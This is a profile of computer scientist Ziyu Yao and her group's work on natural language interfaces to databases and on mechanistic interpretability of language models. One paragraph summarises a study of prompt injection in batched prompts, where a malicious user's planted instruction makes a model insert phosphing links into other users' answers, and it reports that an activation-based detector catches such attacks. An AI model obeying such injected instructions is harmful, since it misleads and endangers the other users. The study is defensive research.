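# Ziyu Yao: from natural language processing at Ohio State to interpretability research at George Mason University

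## Career, research group and basic ideas

Ziyu Yao is a computer scientist and assistant professor at George Mason University in Fairfax, Virginia. She works in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, and her career so far has had two main subjects. The older one is the natural language interface, a system that lets people use a database, program or device by writing ordinary sentences. The newer one is mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a language model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. (A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one.)

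Her current project, which she outlined in George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026), combines the two subjects. She and her students want to find out how language models, while writing code, apply a programming language's syntax, recall what its parts mean, and reason. She is also one of 27 authors on *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that considers whether understanding how models work makes them safer.

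### Education and early career

According to her CV (Yao, 2024), Yao studied communication engineering at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications from 2011 to 2015. She began language research in 2015 as an intern at Tsinghua University, where Minlie Huang mentored her. She published two papers with Huang in 2016, one on filtering spam out of Chinese tweets and one on classifying texts.

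She then moved to Ohio State University, where she did a PhD under Huan Sun from 2015 to 2021 and wrote her dissertation on natural language interfaces. She also did four summer internships in those years. At Fujitsu Laboratories of America in 2017, she worked with Mehdi Bahrami and Wei-Peng Chen, and Chen became a co-author of StaQC, her collection of programming questions and code answers from the forum Stack Overflow. At Microsoft Research in 2018, her mentors were Yizhe Zhang and Bill Dolan, and she wrote a manuscript with them on chatbots that try to draw out the user's interest. Graham Neubig supervised her at Carnegie Mellon University in 2020, and their paper on learning to edit tree structures step by step came out the next year. In 2021 she worked remotely for Microsoft's Semantic Machines team with Anthony Platanios.

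Ohio State's graduate school gave Yao its most prestigious award, the Presidential Fellowship, in November 2020. In 2021, her department described her research in Ohio State University's *Ph.D. Student Ziyu Yao to join George Mason as Assistant Professor*, listing interfaces to computer programs, interfaces in which people and machines work together, and interfaces that keep learning from their users, but not interpretability. She started at George Mason in August 2021 and, according to her homepage, has co-led the university's natural language processing group with Antonios Anastasopoulos since then.

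### The group and its people

Anastasopoulos works on machine translation, speech recognition and endangered languages, so his half of the group has fairly different interests from Yao's. A third faculty member, Kenton Murray, joined in August 2026. The group, which calls itself George Mason NLP, had fourteen doctoral students in December 2026.

Of Yao's students, Daking Rai has done the most to turn the lab towards interpretability. He came from Kathmandu, where he had taken a degree at Tribhuvan University and worked as a machine learning engineer. In an early profile, he described his topic as explaining neural semantic parsers, which turn sentences into database queries. By 2024 he was leading a survey of interpretability research with Yao. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is a guide for newcomers,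 organised around research tasks. In his résumé of October 2024, Rai expected to finish his doctorate in August 2026. The group still listed him as a PhD student in December, with no defence or new job announced.

Hao Yan and Saurabh Srivastava joined the lab in spring 2022, at about the same time as Rai. Yan began with systems that learn from a user's corrections and has moved on to code generation and safety. Srivastava worked on writing better prompts and on extracting structured information from text. The extraction work included a collection of about 4,000 emails labeled with the events they mention. He defended his thesis in July 2026 and is joining Adobe. Murong Yue, who arrived in autumn 2022, studies reasoning and agents (language models that act through tools). She also does much of the lab's work on education. Mohamed Aghzal, whom Yao advises jointly with the roboticist Erion Plaku,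 started in 2023 and works on planning.

A few outside collaborators recur in Yao's work. She still works with Huan Sun, her former adviser, and in March 2026 announced a grant from the Foresight Institute for their joint interpretability work. Yu Su and Wen-tau Yih helped build the interactive database systems of 2019 and 2020, and Yih worked with her on another paper in 2023. Yilun Zhou, of Salesforce Research, has written with Rai and Yao on both text-to-SQL and interpretability. Kevin Moran, a software engineering specialist who left George Mason for the University of Central Florida, shares a National Science Foundation grant with Yao and Denys Poshyvanyk of William & Mary. The grant provides about $1.1 million from 2023 to 2027 for making models of source code easier to understand. Jennifer Suh, who works in mathematics education at George Mason, collaborates with Yao on the classroom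 project.

### Cheaper reasoning, planning and a simulated classroom

One line of the lab's work tries to make reasoning cheaper. Yue led a paper on "cascades" at ICLR 2024, a major machine learning conference, with partners at Microsoft Research and Virginia Tech. In a cascade, a weak, cheap model tries each question first, and only some questions go on to a strong, expensive one. For illustration, if the weak model costs 5% as much as the strong one and passes on 30% of the questions, the total cost is 5% + 30%, or 35% of the cost of using the strong model alone. The hard part is choosing which questions to pass on, because each wrong answer accepted from the weak model lowers accuracy.

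Weak models can also help strong ones by rewriting their prompts. In *Instances Need More Care*, Srivastava, Huang and colleagues (2024) had one model rewrite the prompt for each question before another answered it. When the older GPT-3.5 rewrote prompts for the stronger GPT-4, the results matched and occasionally beat those GPT-4 achieved with its own rewriting. Some services save money by putting many users' questions into a single prompt, which avoids processing the shared instructions repeatedly. Yue and Yao (2025) showed in *Efficient but Vulnerable* that a malicious user can then slip in an instruction that spoils everyone else's answers, for instance by adding phishing links. Every model they tested was susceptible. Warnings in the prompt did little for the smaller models, but a detector that reads the model's internal activations, a small practical use of interpretability, caught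 attacks with about 95% accuracy.

Aghzal's research on planning includes a study of where web agents fail. Researchers usually test these agents, which are language models that click and type their way through websites, only on whether they finish a task. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) split the job into making a plan, carrying out its steps, and revising the plan when something fails. They compared plans in ordinary English with plans in PDDL, a formal language for describing actions and goals. The PDDL plans were more concise and stuck more closely to the goal. But execution, such as finding the right button on a page, was still the main bottleneck, so better reasoning alone would not have fixed the agents they studied.

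The education project began as MathVC, a virtual classroom in which language models play several pupils who work on a mathematics problem with a real pupil. Yao and Suh won a three-year National Science Foundation grant for it in August 2024, and in July 2025 they ran a week-long summer camp for 40 middle-school children. Until recently, there was little data for checking whether simulated pupils behave like real ones, since most collections of classroom talk record a teacher or tutor speaking with students. For *PeerMathDial*, Yue, Mcglone and colleagues (2026) recorded pupils solving problems with one another in middle-school classrooms. The dataset has 55 dialogues and 6,406 turns. They used it to measure what happens after a teacher steps in, to compare the confidence pupils reported in surveys with their behaviour, and to test how well language models predict the next kind of move in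 a discussion. The dataset covers a few groups in detail, but all of the talk comes from 27 children, so it is weak evidence about pupils in general.

### From a question to a database query

One short sentence, "Which students live in Fairfax?", is enough to explain the few technical ideas behind the rest of Yao's work.

Semantic parsing means translating a sentence like this into a formal expression that a computer can execute. When the output is a query in SQL, the standard database language, the task is text-to-SQL. Suppose a university keeps a table called "students" with a column for names and a column for cities. The right translation is then:

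`SELECT name FROM students WHERE city = 'Fairfax'`

To do this, the parser has to identify the relevant table, the column to return, the column to filter on and the value to look for. Hardly any of these appear explicitly in the question. It contains neither "name" nor "city", so the parser has to infer those columns from "which students" and "live in".

Now suppose the table has two city columns, one for the home address and one for the address during term. The question could reasonably refer to either, and both give a query that runs. If the parser picks the wrong column, the user gets a list of names with no sign of the error. Someone who can read SQL might notice, but most people who need such an interface can't. Interactive semantic parsing addresses this by having the user clarify or correct parts of the query, here by asking which address they mean.

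### How a transformer arrives at the next token

Today's parsers are usually language models, which write the query one token at a time. They often split a name into several tokens, such as "Fair" and "fax" for Fairfax. After writing `city = 'Fair`, the model should choose "fax" next. A plausible mistake is "banks", which would make the query look for Fairbanks, Alaska.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token position in the text, and updates it layer by layer. Leaving out some details, Rai and colleagues write the update at one position as

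h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention heads add to it, and f(l) is what its feed-forward neurons add. The starting point, h(0), is a stored vector for the token, in this case "Fair". Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

An attention head moves information between positions. At the position of "Fair", the head computes a "query" vector from the current total and takes its dot product with a "key" vector from every position up to that point. It divides these dot products by the square root of the number of entries in a key vector and turns the results into weights that sum to one. Its output is the weighted average of the "value" vectors from the same positions. If nearly all the weight falls on "fax" in the user's question, the head in effect copies "fax" from the question to the end of the unfinished query.

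A feed-forward neuron works within a single position. It has an input pattern k and an output vector v, both fixed after training. The neuron computes a number m = σ(k·x + b), where x is the incoming vector, b is a constant and σ is a simple nonlinear function. It then adds m times v to the total. For example, a neuron that responds to the beginnings of place names might add a vector that favours their usual endings.

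After the last layer, L, the model compares the total with a vector u for each token in its vocabulary. The dot product u·h(L) is that token's logit, its raw score before the model turns scores into probabilities. And because h(L) is a sum, the logit is a sum too:

logit = u·h(0) + u·a(1) + u·f(1) + … + u·a(L) + u·f(L)

The attention and feed-forward terms split further into one number for each head and each neuron, plus a constant. A researcher can therefore see how much each head or neuron directly raised or lowered the score of "fax". Real models also rescale the vectors. Rai and colleagues omit this step from the formula, and the sum is exact only when the scale is held fixed.

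Some invented numbers make this concrete:

| Contribution | "fax" | "banks" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector for "Fair" | 1 | 2 |
| Place-name neuron | 2 | 2 |
| Head that copies from the question | 3 | 0 |
| Logit | 6 | 4 |

If these were the only two candidates, a two-point lead would give "fax" a probability of about 88%. The breakdown also shows when the answer appeared, since "banks" is still ahead by 4 to 3 before the copying head acts. Researchers can check such intermediate scores in a real model by comparing the partial total with the vocabulary vectors, a technique called the "logit lens".

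### Circuits, ablation and steering

Rai and colleagues explain a mechanism that fits this example well and would explain how the copying head finds the right place in the question. Elhage and colleagues discovered it in a toy model in 2021. An earlier head, at the position of "fax" in the question, adds the information that the preceding token was "Fair". When the model later writes "Fair" in the query, the copying head gives most of its weight to that position and so retrieves "fax". The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, which is a subset of a model's components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. This one, the induction circuit, continues any sequence that has already occurred in the text.

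The earlier head does not appear in the table because it adds nothing directly to the logit of "fax" at the end of the query, but the copying fails without it. Measuring only direct contributions can therefore miss half of a circuit, which is one reason researchers also intervene in the model and observe the effects.

In ablation, the simplest intervention, the researcher removes or neutralises a component's contribution to see what depends on it. Without the copying head, "fax" drops from 6 to 3, "banks" stays at 4, and the model queries the database for students in Fairbanks. Removing the earlier head has the same effect indirectly. Setting a head's output to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so that it fails for reasons unrelated to the question. Many researchers therefore substitute the head's average output. Other components may also compensate for the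 missing one, making an important head look dispensable.

Steering changes a model's internal activations while it runs in order to change its output. A common method is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as prompts about Fairfax and prompts about Fairbanks, and take the difference v between their average vectors at a chosen layer. Adding a multiple of v to the residual stream then shifts the model towards one set. If this raises the score for "banks" by three points and doesn't change the score for "fax", "banks" has the higher score, 7 to 6, although the user's question is the same and no component has been removed. Successful steering proves that v can control the output, but it takes an ablation or a similar test to determine whether the model relies on v when nobody intervenes.

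## Database question systems and the move to interpretability

Yao's CV lists her 2021 dissertation as *On Advancing Natural Language Interfaces: Data Collection, Model Development, and User Interaction*. As the subtitle suggests, her work at Ohio State involved gathering pairs of questions and programs, building models that connect the two, and working out how a system can consult the person who asked. To ask that person about the right things, a system must detect its own likely errors, which turned out to be hard.

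### Programming answers and if-then recipes

The data came from Stack Overflow. An accepted answer often contains several pieces of code, and some of them only demonstrate the output or import a library. Researchers who wanted question-and-code pairs usually took the first piece or all of them. For *StaQC*, Yao, Weld and colleagues (2018) instead trained a classifier on examples that four undergraduates had labelled by hand. For each piece of code, the classifier reads the code, the question's title and the text just before and after, and predicts whether the code solves the problem by itself. On Python it scored 0.84 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.64 for taking every piece.

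The finished dataset has 147,546 Python pairs and 119,519 SQL pairs. More than half come from answers with only one piece of code, which didn't need the classifier. When the team retrained an existing code-search model on the SQL pairs, its score for ranking the right code near the top rose from 0.51 to 0.57, where 1 means the right code always comes first.

Yao's first interactive parser, presented at the AAAI conference in 2019, handled "if-then recipes" from the website IFTTT. A recipe such as "if I like a tweet, save the link in Evernote" has four components: a trigger service, a trigger event, an action service and an action. One user described a recipe only as "record to evernote", and about 80% of the descriptions in the standard test set were ambiguous. Yao, Li, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Semantic Parsing for If-Then Recipes via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*,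 trained the parser by trial and error, with a reward for each correct component, a penalty for each wrong one and a smaller penalty for each question. The parser tended to settle the event before the service, since an event such as liking a tweet implies that the service is Twitter.

With a simulated user, the system got all four components right for 89.4% of recipes and asked roughly two questions per recipe. A parser that couldn't ask questions got 37.4% right. When two students played the user on the vaguest recipes, accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 87.8% for that group in simulation. The students made typing errors and used expressions that the simulator had never produced.

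### MISP, step by step

The if-then parser relied on every recipe having the same four slots. *Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2019) introduced MISP, a design meant to suit any parser that builds its output in steps.

Yao, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *An Imitation Game for Learning Semantic Parsers from User Interaction*, give a good example of MISP at work. A table of basketball players has columns for the player, nationality, school or club team, and position. The user asks, "How many schools or teams had jalen rose?" A parser called SQLova answers such questions by filling the slots of a fixed query pattern, and it starts well:

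`SELECT COUNT(School/Club Team) WHERE ...`

In MISP, this unfinished query is the agent's state, and it comes with the probability the parser gave to each choice so far. The next slot is the column for the condition, and the parser picks "School/Club Team" again. If nobody intervened, the finished query would look for a school named Jalen Rose, run without an error and return zero.

An error detector checks each new choice, in the simplest version by comparing the choice's probability with a threshold such as 0.95. The second "School/Club Team" falls below the threshold, so a question generator turns it into a question in ordinary English. With the 2019 templates, the user would see "Does the system need to consider any conditions about 'School/Club Team'?" The templates are specific to SQL but not to basketball, so they work for other databases too.

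The user answers no. The part that updates the query is the "world model", a grand name for something fairly simple. It is the original parser with the rejected option blocked. The parser's next choice for the slot is "Player", and it then fills in the equals sign and the name:

`SELECT COUNT(School/Club Team) WHERE Player = 'jalen rose'`

If the user had said yes, the parser would have kept its choice and moved on. If the user rejects the first choice and three alternatives, MISP keeps the first. The timing of the question matters because later choices build on earlier ones. Once the condition is about schools, any value the parser puts after the equals sign will be wrong. MISP reuses the parser for its updates, so nobody has to train a second model.

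### Accuracy with simulated and real users

The main rival was DialSQL, which Izzeddin Gur and colleagues published in 2018. It treats the parser as a black box and uses a separate neural network to find errors in the resulting query. The table gives the share of queries that matched the correct one, with a simulated user answering the questions. WikiSQL contains simple questions about single Wikipedia tables, while Spider's queries can join several tables and group the results.

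| Dataset and parser | System | Correct queries | Questions per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL, SQLNet | No interaction | 61.5% | 0 |
| WikiSQL, SQLNet | DialSQL | 69.0% | 2.4 |
| WikiSQL, SQLNet | MISP, threshold 0.8 | 72.9% | 1.1 |
| WikiSQL, SQLNet | MISP, threshold 0.95 | 78.2% | 1.7 |
| WikiSQL, SQLova | No interaction | 79.7% | 0 |
| WikiSQL, SQLova | MISP, threshold 0.95 | 91.2% | 0.8 |
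| Spider, SyntaxSQLNet | No interaction | 19.0% | 0 |
| Spider, SyntaxSQLNet | MISP, threshold 0.95 | 30.0% | 3.9 |

MISP beat DialSQL with fewer than half as many questions. But this comparison covers only WikiSQL and one parser, and it uses DialSQL's published score because Gur's team had not released the code. Nobody compared the two systems on Spider. On that dataset, around 60% of the probability-based detector's questions were about errors the user couldn't repair, either because the right option was too far down the parser's list or because an earlier mistake had already spoiled the query.

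The simulated user also made the task easier, because it looked up the correct query and never gave a wrong answer. When Yao and colleagues had three graduate students answer the questions for 100 examples per parser, the gains were smaller. SQLNet improved from 58.0% to 63.3%, compared with 77.0% in simulation. SQLova improved from 83.0% to 83.7%, but the share of its queries that returned the right result fell from 89% to 88%.

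The team blamed the set-up, because the students were answering for people who had written questions such as "name the city for kanjiža" and often couldn't tell what those people meant. In a second round, the students first saw the table's contents and the correct query, and SQLova reached 90.7%. This supports the explanation, but the test was generous, since real users know what they want to find out but haven't seen the correct query. The benefit for real users probably falls between the two results.

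These scores are all outdated, since general-purpose language models in 2026 routinely write SQL far more complex than these parsers could handle. But users' questions can still be ambiguous, and being better at SQL doesn't help a model determine which of two addresses a user meant.

### Learning from the user's answers

MISP discarded every correction once the query was finished. The 2020 method, NEIL, turns the corrections into training data. It uses imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying someone's demonstrated choices. The usual approach requires a demonstration at every step, which no user would tolerate.

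NEIL starts with a parser trained on a small set of labelled examples. At each step of parsing a new question, it checks whether the parser's most probable choice has a probability of at least 0.95. If so, it accepts the choice and records it as correct. If not, it prompts the user to choose and records the answer. If the user rejects all the options, that step gets zero weight in training. After every 1,000 questions, NEIL retrains the parser on all the user answers and accepted choices collected so far.

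The parser's confident choices fill in the steps that nobody demonstrated, but this is also the method's weakness, because a confident choice can be wrong. If the parser had given "School/Club Team" a probability of 0.97 in the basketball query, NEIL would have stored the mistake as a correct example without asking the user, and the next version of the parser would have learned from it.

Yao and colleagues worked out how much harm this can do. For a parser trained on complete expert annotations, the expected error over a whole query is the number of decisions times the average error per decision. The upper limit for NEIL adds a term that depends on how often the parser is wrong but confident enough not to ask. This term grows with the square of the number of decisions, so long queries are potentially much riskier than short ones. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of questions in each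 round and a convex loss function (one with no misleading local low points). Neural parsers don't satisfy the second assumption, so the proof can suggest which factors matter, but evidence about these parsers has to come from experiments.

On WikiSQL, NEIL started from 10% of the training data and reached 77.6% accuracy, against 79.4% with full expert annotation, while using less than a tenth as many annotations. Each annotation is a single decision, so an expert who writes out the basketball query provides five, while a user who corrects one column provides one. The count does not measure how long each annotation takes.

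NEIL needed a reasonably good starting parser. With only 1% of the data, about 500 examples, accuracy fell far behind. On Spider, NEIL also fell well short of full annotation, and the saving in annotations was smaller. An idealised version of NEIL that detected all its own errors matched the expert-trained parser on WikiSQL with 6% of the annotations, so better error detection would have closed the gap. But the parsers tended to be overconfident, and more training data didn't fix this.

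The experiments used only simulated users. Real users give some wrong answers, and NEIL would store those as correct examples. The results support the claim that a few well-placed corrections can replace most expert labels, provided the corrections are accurate.

### Written feedback and better tokens

At George Mason, the lab first tried to make corrections more natural. With MISP, a user can only answer the system's questions. It would be easier to read an explanation of the finished query and write "I meant the player, not the school". Training a parser to act on such remarks takes many examples, and an earlier team had found that crowd workers needed about six minutes to write each one.

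In *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing*, Yan, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to write remarks on wrong database queries. They used a template to describe how each wrong query differed from the correct one ("find this column in place of that one"), then had the model rephrase the description as a person would. They produced about 2,400 remarks on the errors of a parser called EditSQL and added them to the human-written examples. The share of EditSQL's errors that the correction model fixed completely rose from 25.7% to 29.2%. Adding the raw templates instead produced no gain, so the human-sounding wording mattered.

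The test remarks came from people, so this is better evidence than a test with a simulated user who answers perfectly. But the remarks were taken from an existing collection, and nobody used the system live. The team also built an automatic evaluation method to choose between versions of the simulator. Its rankings agreed with human rankings more than older measures did, but the correlation was only 0.19.

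The other parsing paper of 2023, *Improving Generalization in Language Model-Based Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing* by Rai, Wang and colleagues, rewrote database names and SQL keywords to make them easier for language models to interpret. Language models learn what words mean from ordinary text, but they often break these names and keywords into meaningless tokens. T5, for example, split `avg` into "a", "v" and "g", so the researchers wrote it out as "average". They also put spaces into names like `booking_status_code`. These changes alone raised T5's share of exactly correct queries on Spider from 64.6% to 71.8%.

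They also placed matching markers around each part of the question and the corresponding part of the query, which helped with new combinations of familiar parts. On the hardest test, which had both new combinations and unfamiliar databases, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 54.2% with the token changes and to 61.0% with the markers as well. A practical drawback is that someone or something must first divide the question correctly. On the regular Spider test, the markers made the improved parser slightly worse.

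### Can people use an explanation?

Both papers improved a parser's output without examining how the parser worked. Rai had begun to study that question a few months earlier. In *Explaining Large Language Model-Based Neural Semantic Parsers (Student Abstract)*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) wrote that it was "still unclear" why language models parsed so well. They compared methods that score each input word by its influence on each token of the query. To test a method, they removed the words it rated highest and measured how much less predictable the model's output became. They also checked how well the model performed with only those words. The most faithful method was an adaptation of the Shapley value, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words.

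They then judged by eye whether its explanations made sense, using a sample of only 20 correct and 20 incorrect queries. The explanations made sense for 85% of the correct queries and 70% of the incorrect ones. An explanation can evidently look sensible when the query is wrong, which makes reading explanations a less reliable way to catch errors.

Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, tested this with 97 students who had no programming background. Each student judged a parser's answers to 30 questions, of which it had answered 17 correctly. One group saw only the parser's confidence. A second group also saw the most influential words in the question, and a third got a full step-by-step explanation of the query in plain English.

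The amount of explanation made almost no difference to accuracy. All three groups judged about 60% of the answers correctly, and a student who accepted every answer would have scored 57%. They recognised 70% of the right answers but only 48% of the wrong ones, slightly worse than chance. One student wrote, "The AI was often wrong but still convincing, which is concerning." Those with the fullest explanations took twice as long as the others and caught the fewest errors.

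Accuracy trended upward over the 30 questions in the middle group and downward in the other two, so Rai and colleagues recommend a moderate amount of detail. This is modest evidence, since the middle group's overall score was no better. The study also had no group without explanations, so it doesn't measure whether explanations helped or hurt overall.

The parser's confidence scores also matter for the older work. They averaged above 95% even when the answer was wrong. A system like MISP asks the user a question when probabilities are low, so with a parser like this one it could easily fail to ask about a mistake. However, these scores are averages over whole queries, which can hide a low probability for a single token.

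### From parsers to the inside of models

The lab's first large interpretability project was its work with Moran and Poshyvanyk on models of source code, funded by a National Science Foundation grant. George Mason's announcement, *Moran and Yao to study interpretability for neural language models* (2023), gives the university's portion of the grant as $745,197. The researchers planned to intervene on these models to connect their predictions to programming concepts that people understand. They also planned to explain individual predictions, for instance in program repair, and to let developers correct a model after reading its explanation, which is close to what MISP did for database users.

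The move to interpretability happened mostly between 2023 and 2024 and overlapped with the work on database question systems. Rai's study of explanations appeared in January 2023, the two parsing papers followed in May, and the grant began in October. In 2024, Rai and Yao published their first study of neurons inside a language model and their review of the field, but the user study of parser explanations also came out that October.

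Yao has said little in these documents about why she moved to interpretability. In her April 2024 CV, she wrote that she had "recently" become very interested in large language models, and listed their interpretability after planning, reasoning, safety and trustworthiness, but she gave no reason. None of the invited talk titles she listed mentions interpretability. Her interest in trust is older. A poster from her Ohio State years is titled *On Building an Effective and Trustworthy Natural Language Interface*, and in the 2019 MISP paper, she and her co-authors gave the "lack of interpretability" of neural networks as one reason why users struggle to check a parser's results.

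The order of the work suggests a more specific reason. Interactive parsing needs a reliable sign that the parser has made a mistake. The parser's probabilities were a poor sign, and highlighting the influential words didn't help people much, so it was natural to look next at the model's internal computations. This is an inference from the dates and results, and there are simpler explanations. Large language models were taking over the field in those years, and Yao had a student who wanted to know how they worked.

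## Experiments on the internal workings of language models

The lab's first experiment inside a language model was about chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. People often prompt for it with a few worked examples, and earlier studies had found that some parts of these examples matter more than others. For instance, a model solves fewer problems when the equations are removed. In *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought*, Rai and Yao (2024) looked for the reason in the model's feed-forward neurons.

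### Neurons linked to arithmetic

The researchers used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and GSM8k, a set of school math word problems. While the model worked through examples, they recorded its most active neurons. They then compared each neuron's fixed output vector with the vocabulary to see which tokens it promotes. If enough of its top tokens matched a short list of terms such as "add", "sum" and "+", they showed the top tokens to GPT-4 and asked whether the neuron promoted addition. They did the same for subtraction, multiplication, division, equality, calculation in general, and logical connectors such as "therefore".

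This identified 113 neurons, more than half of them for logical connectors. One of the addition neurons promotes "+", "plus", "and", and the Chinese and Japanese characters for "and".

Rai and Yao disabled the neurons by adding random noise to their output vectors, and accuracy fell from 16.83% to 4.54%. Doing the same to 113 randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 11.37%, so the labelled neurons matter more than others. Their activity also explained some of the earlier findings about prompts. When the examples had no equations, these neurons were active 842 times instead of 1,119, and accuracy was 12.58%.

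They concluded that activity in these neurons is necessary for reasoning but not sufficient, and they have good evidence that it is not sufficient. When they replaced the numerical answers in the examples with irrelevant words, so that 21 − 15 equalled "Dawson", accuracy fell to 7.58%, but the neurons were active almost as often as before (1,087 times). The model still wrote out similar steps, but it used the words as variables and lost track of them.

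The word "necessary" is harder to defend, because the damaged model still solved a few problems and the noise itself can disrupt a model. In Llama 3 8B, adding noise to just 10 to 20 random neurons cut accuracy from 45.23% to under 2%, which made the test useless for that model.

### Mental arithmetic at the last token

Neurons work within a single token position, so this study couldn't explain how a model combines numbers from different parts of a problem. To solve 42 + 20 − 15, for example, a transformer could add 42 and 20 at the position of "20" in its early layers, then subtract 15 later. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B can do nearly all of the computation at the last token of the prompt, and that it starts surprisingly late.

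They developed two techniques to test this. The first, context-aware mean ablation, removes the information a token's vector contains about the rest of the problem. For "42", the researchers run the model on many problems with 42 in the same place and different numbers elsewhere, then average the vectors at that position at a given layer. The average keeps information about the number 42 and the general form of the problem, but not about the other numbers. If the model still gets the right answer with these averages in place of the real vectors, it didn't need to move information about the numbers between tokens up to that layer.

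The second technique, attention-based peeking, blocks all attention in a layer except the connections the researchers choose. They always kept attention to the marker at the start of the text, because the model failed without it.

On sums of three numbers, the averages could replace the real vectors through the first 15 of the model's 32 layers. The last token then needed to attend to the other tokens for two layers, after which it could finish the calculation alone. This stripped-down model solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model solved. The two layers contain 64 attention heads, and accuracy was still 95.5% after the team removed 59 of them. Three of the important heads each attended mainly to a different number in the sum.

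A stripped-down model could work differently from the full one, so the team also blocked the last token's attention to the other tokens in the full model, one layer at a time. Blocking it in the first of the two transfer layers caused a large drop in performance on every type of problem, which is good evidence that the full model uses this route too.

However, the finding is narrow. The stripped-down model answered "What is the sum of A and B?" perfectly but failed on at least 98% of short word problems and Python programs that required the same calculations. The full model solved nearly all of these. In the older models Pythia and GPT-J, the best stripped-down versions kept only 44% to 79% of the correct answers, depending on the operation.

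### Why models miscount parentheses

Language models that can write useful programs sometimes still get the number of closing parentheses wrong. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, a paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, investigated why, with some of the money from the 2023 grant. A typical prompt is:

```
#print the string 454
print(str(str(454
```

The code needs three closing parentheses. All the models in the study have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the model must choose the right one of these four tokens. Rai and colleagues made a separate sub-task for each number and tested four sizes of GPT-2, the smallest with 124 million parameters, and three models with about 7 billion. All seven scored at least 99% on one and two parentheses. The harder sub-tasks went less well:

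| Model | Three parentheses | Four parentheses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% |

The direct contributions of a single head or neuron to the logits show which token it promotes. Rai and colleagues calculated these contributions for all four closing tokens and counted the head or neuron as correct if no wrong token received a higher contribution than the right one.

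By this measure, one attention head in CodeLlama (head 0 in layer 30) was almost 100% accurate on all four sub-tasks, although the full model averaged 96%.

Such heads are rare. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 reached 70% accuracy on one sub-task, six did so on two, and only this one did so on all four. No neuron reached that accuracy on more than two. A neuron's output vector is fixed, and its activation can only change the vector's strength or sign. One CodeLlama neuron promotes a single parenthesis when its activation is negative. When the activation is positive, it promotes both three and four parentheses, so it can't promote one without the other.

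Rai and colleagues also checked whether components promoted a token only when it was correct. They counted a token as promoted if its score was at least half the component's highest token score. Some components usually promoted the right token when it was correct, but none was selective, and most also promoted wrong tokens. The team therefore proposed that errors come from interference, in which many unreliable components outweigh a few reliable ones.

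### RASTEER

If this is right, strengthening the reliable components should fix the errors. RASTEER, the team's method for doing so, ranks heads by the number of sub-tasks on which they reach 70% accuracy and breaks ties by their F1 score for promoting the right token. It then multiplies the output of the top heads by a constant between 1.1 and 2.0, which the researchers choose for each model using separate examples.

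As a made-up example, suppose the correct token has a logit of 5, including 2 from a reliable head, and a wrong token has a logit of 6, with nothing from that head. Doubling the head's output raises the correct token's logit to 7, so the model chooses it. A real head also affects later layers, so the change is rarely this simple. RASTEER boosts the same heads at every position in every prompt, because nobody knows in advance how many parentheses a line of code will need.

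Boosting ten attention heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on the three- and four-parenthesis sub-tasks. When 60 heads were boosted, all the models reached about 100% on every sub-task, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Boosting neurons had little effect in the smaller models.

A constant boost might make the rest of a model's code worse, so the team also tested the models on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, with 20 heads boosted. CodeLlama's score fell by one problem, from 30.48% to 29.87%. Pythia's rose by one problem, from 10.36% to 10.97%, and Llama 2's rose from 11.58% to 17.07%. With up to 60 heads boosted, CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 points.

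The method also improved accuracy on some arithmetic. With 30 heads boosted, Pythia's accuracy on multiplication rose from 14.41% to 34.66%, and Llama 3 8B's from 74.08% to 80.08%. GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition and subtraction, perhaps because it had no useful signal to strengthen.

### Does interference explain the errors?

RASTEER's success shows that these models contain signals strong enough to correct the output, but it does not show that interference caused the errors. Removing the unreliable components and checking whether the errors disappear would test this more directly, but Rai and colleagues only strengthened the reliable ones.

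The researchers compared RASTEER with a ranking of attention heads based on circuits. To measure each head's importance to a circuit, they replaced its activations with those from a prompt that needed a different number of parentheses and measured how much the prediction changed. Boosting the most important heads worked about as well as RASTEER in models with over a billion parameters, but it didn't help the smaller GPT-2 models on prompts that needed four parentheses.

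In GPT-2 Medium, the team boosted RASTEER's ten heads along with five circuit heads that work at earlier positions. Accuracy dropped from about 100% to 4%, which fits the idea that a head can be important without being a good target for boosting. The five added heads can't affect the final logits directly, and strengthening them probably disturbs the components that depend on them.

But the comparison was uneven because the circuit method needs prompts that the model answers correctly, and no GPT-2 model ever got four parentheses right. Its ranking for these models therefore came only from easier sub-tasks, while RASTEER's used examples from all four sub-tasks.

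In Pythia, boosting either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads could raise accuracy on four parentheses to about 100%. Useful signals are evidently redundant, so a successful boost doesn't show which heads normally determine the answer.

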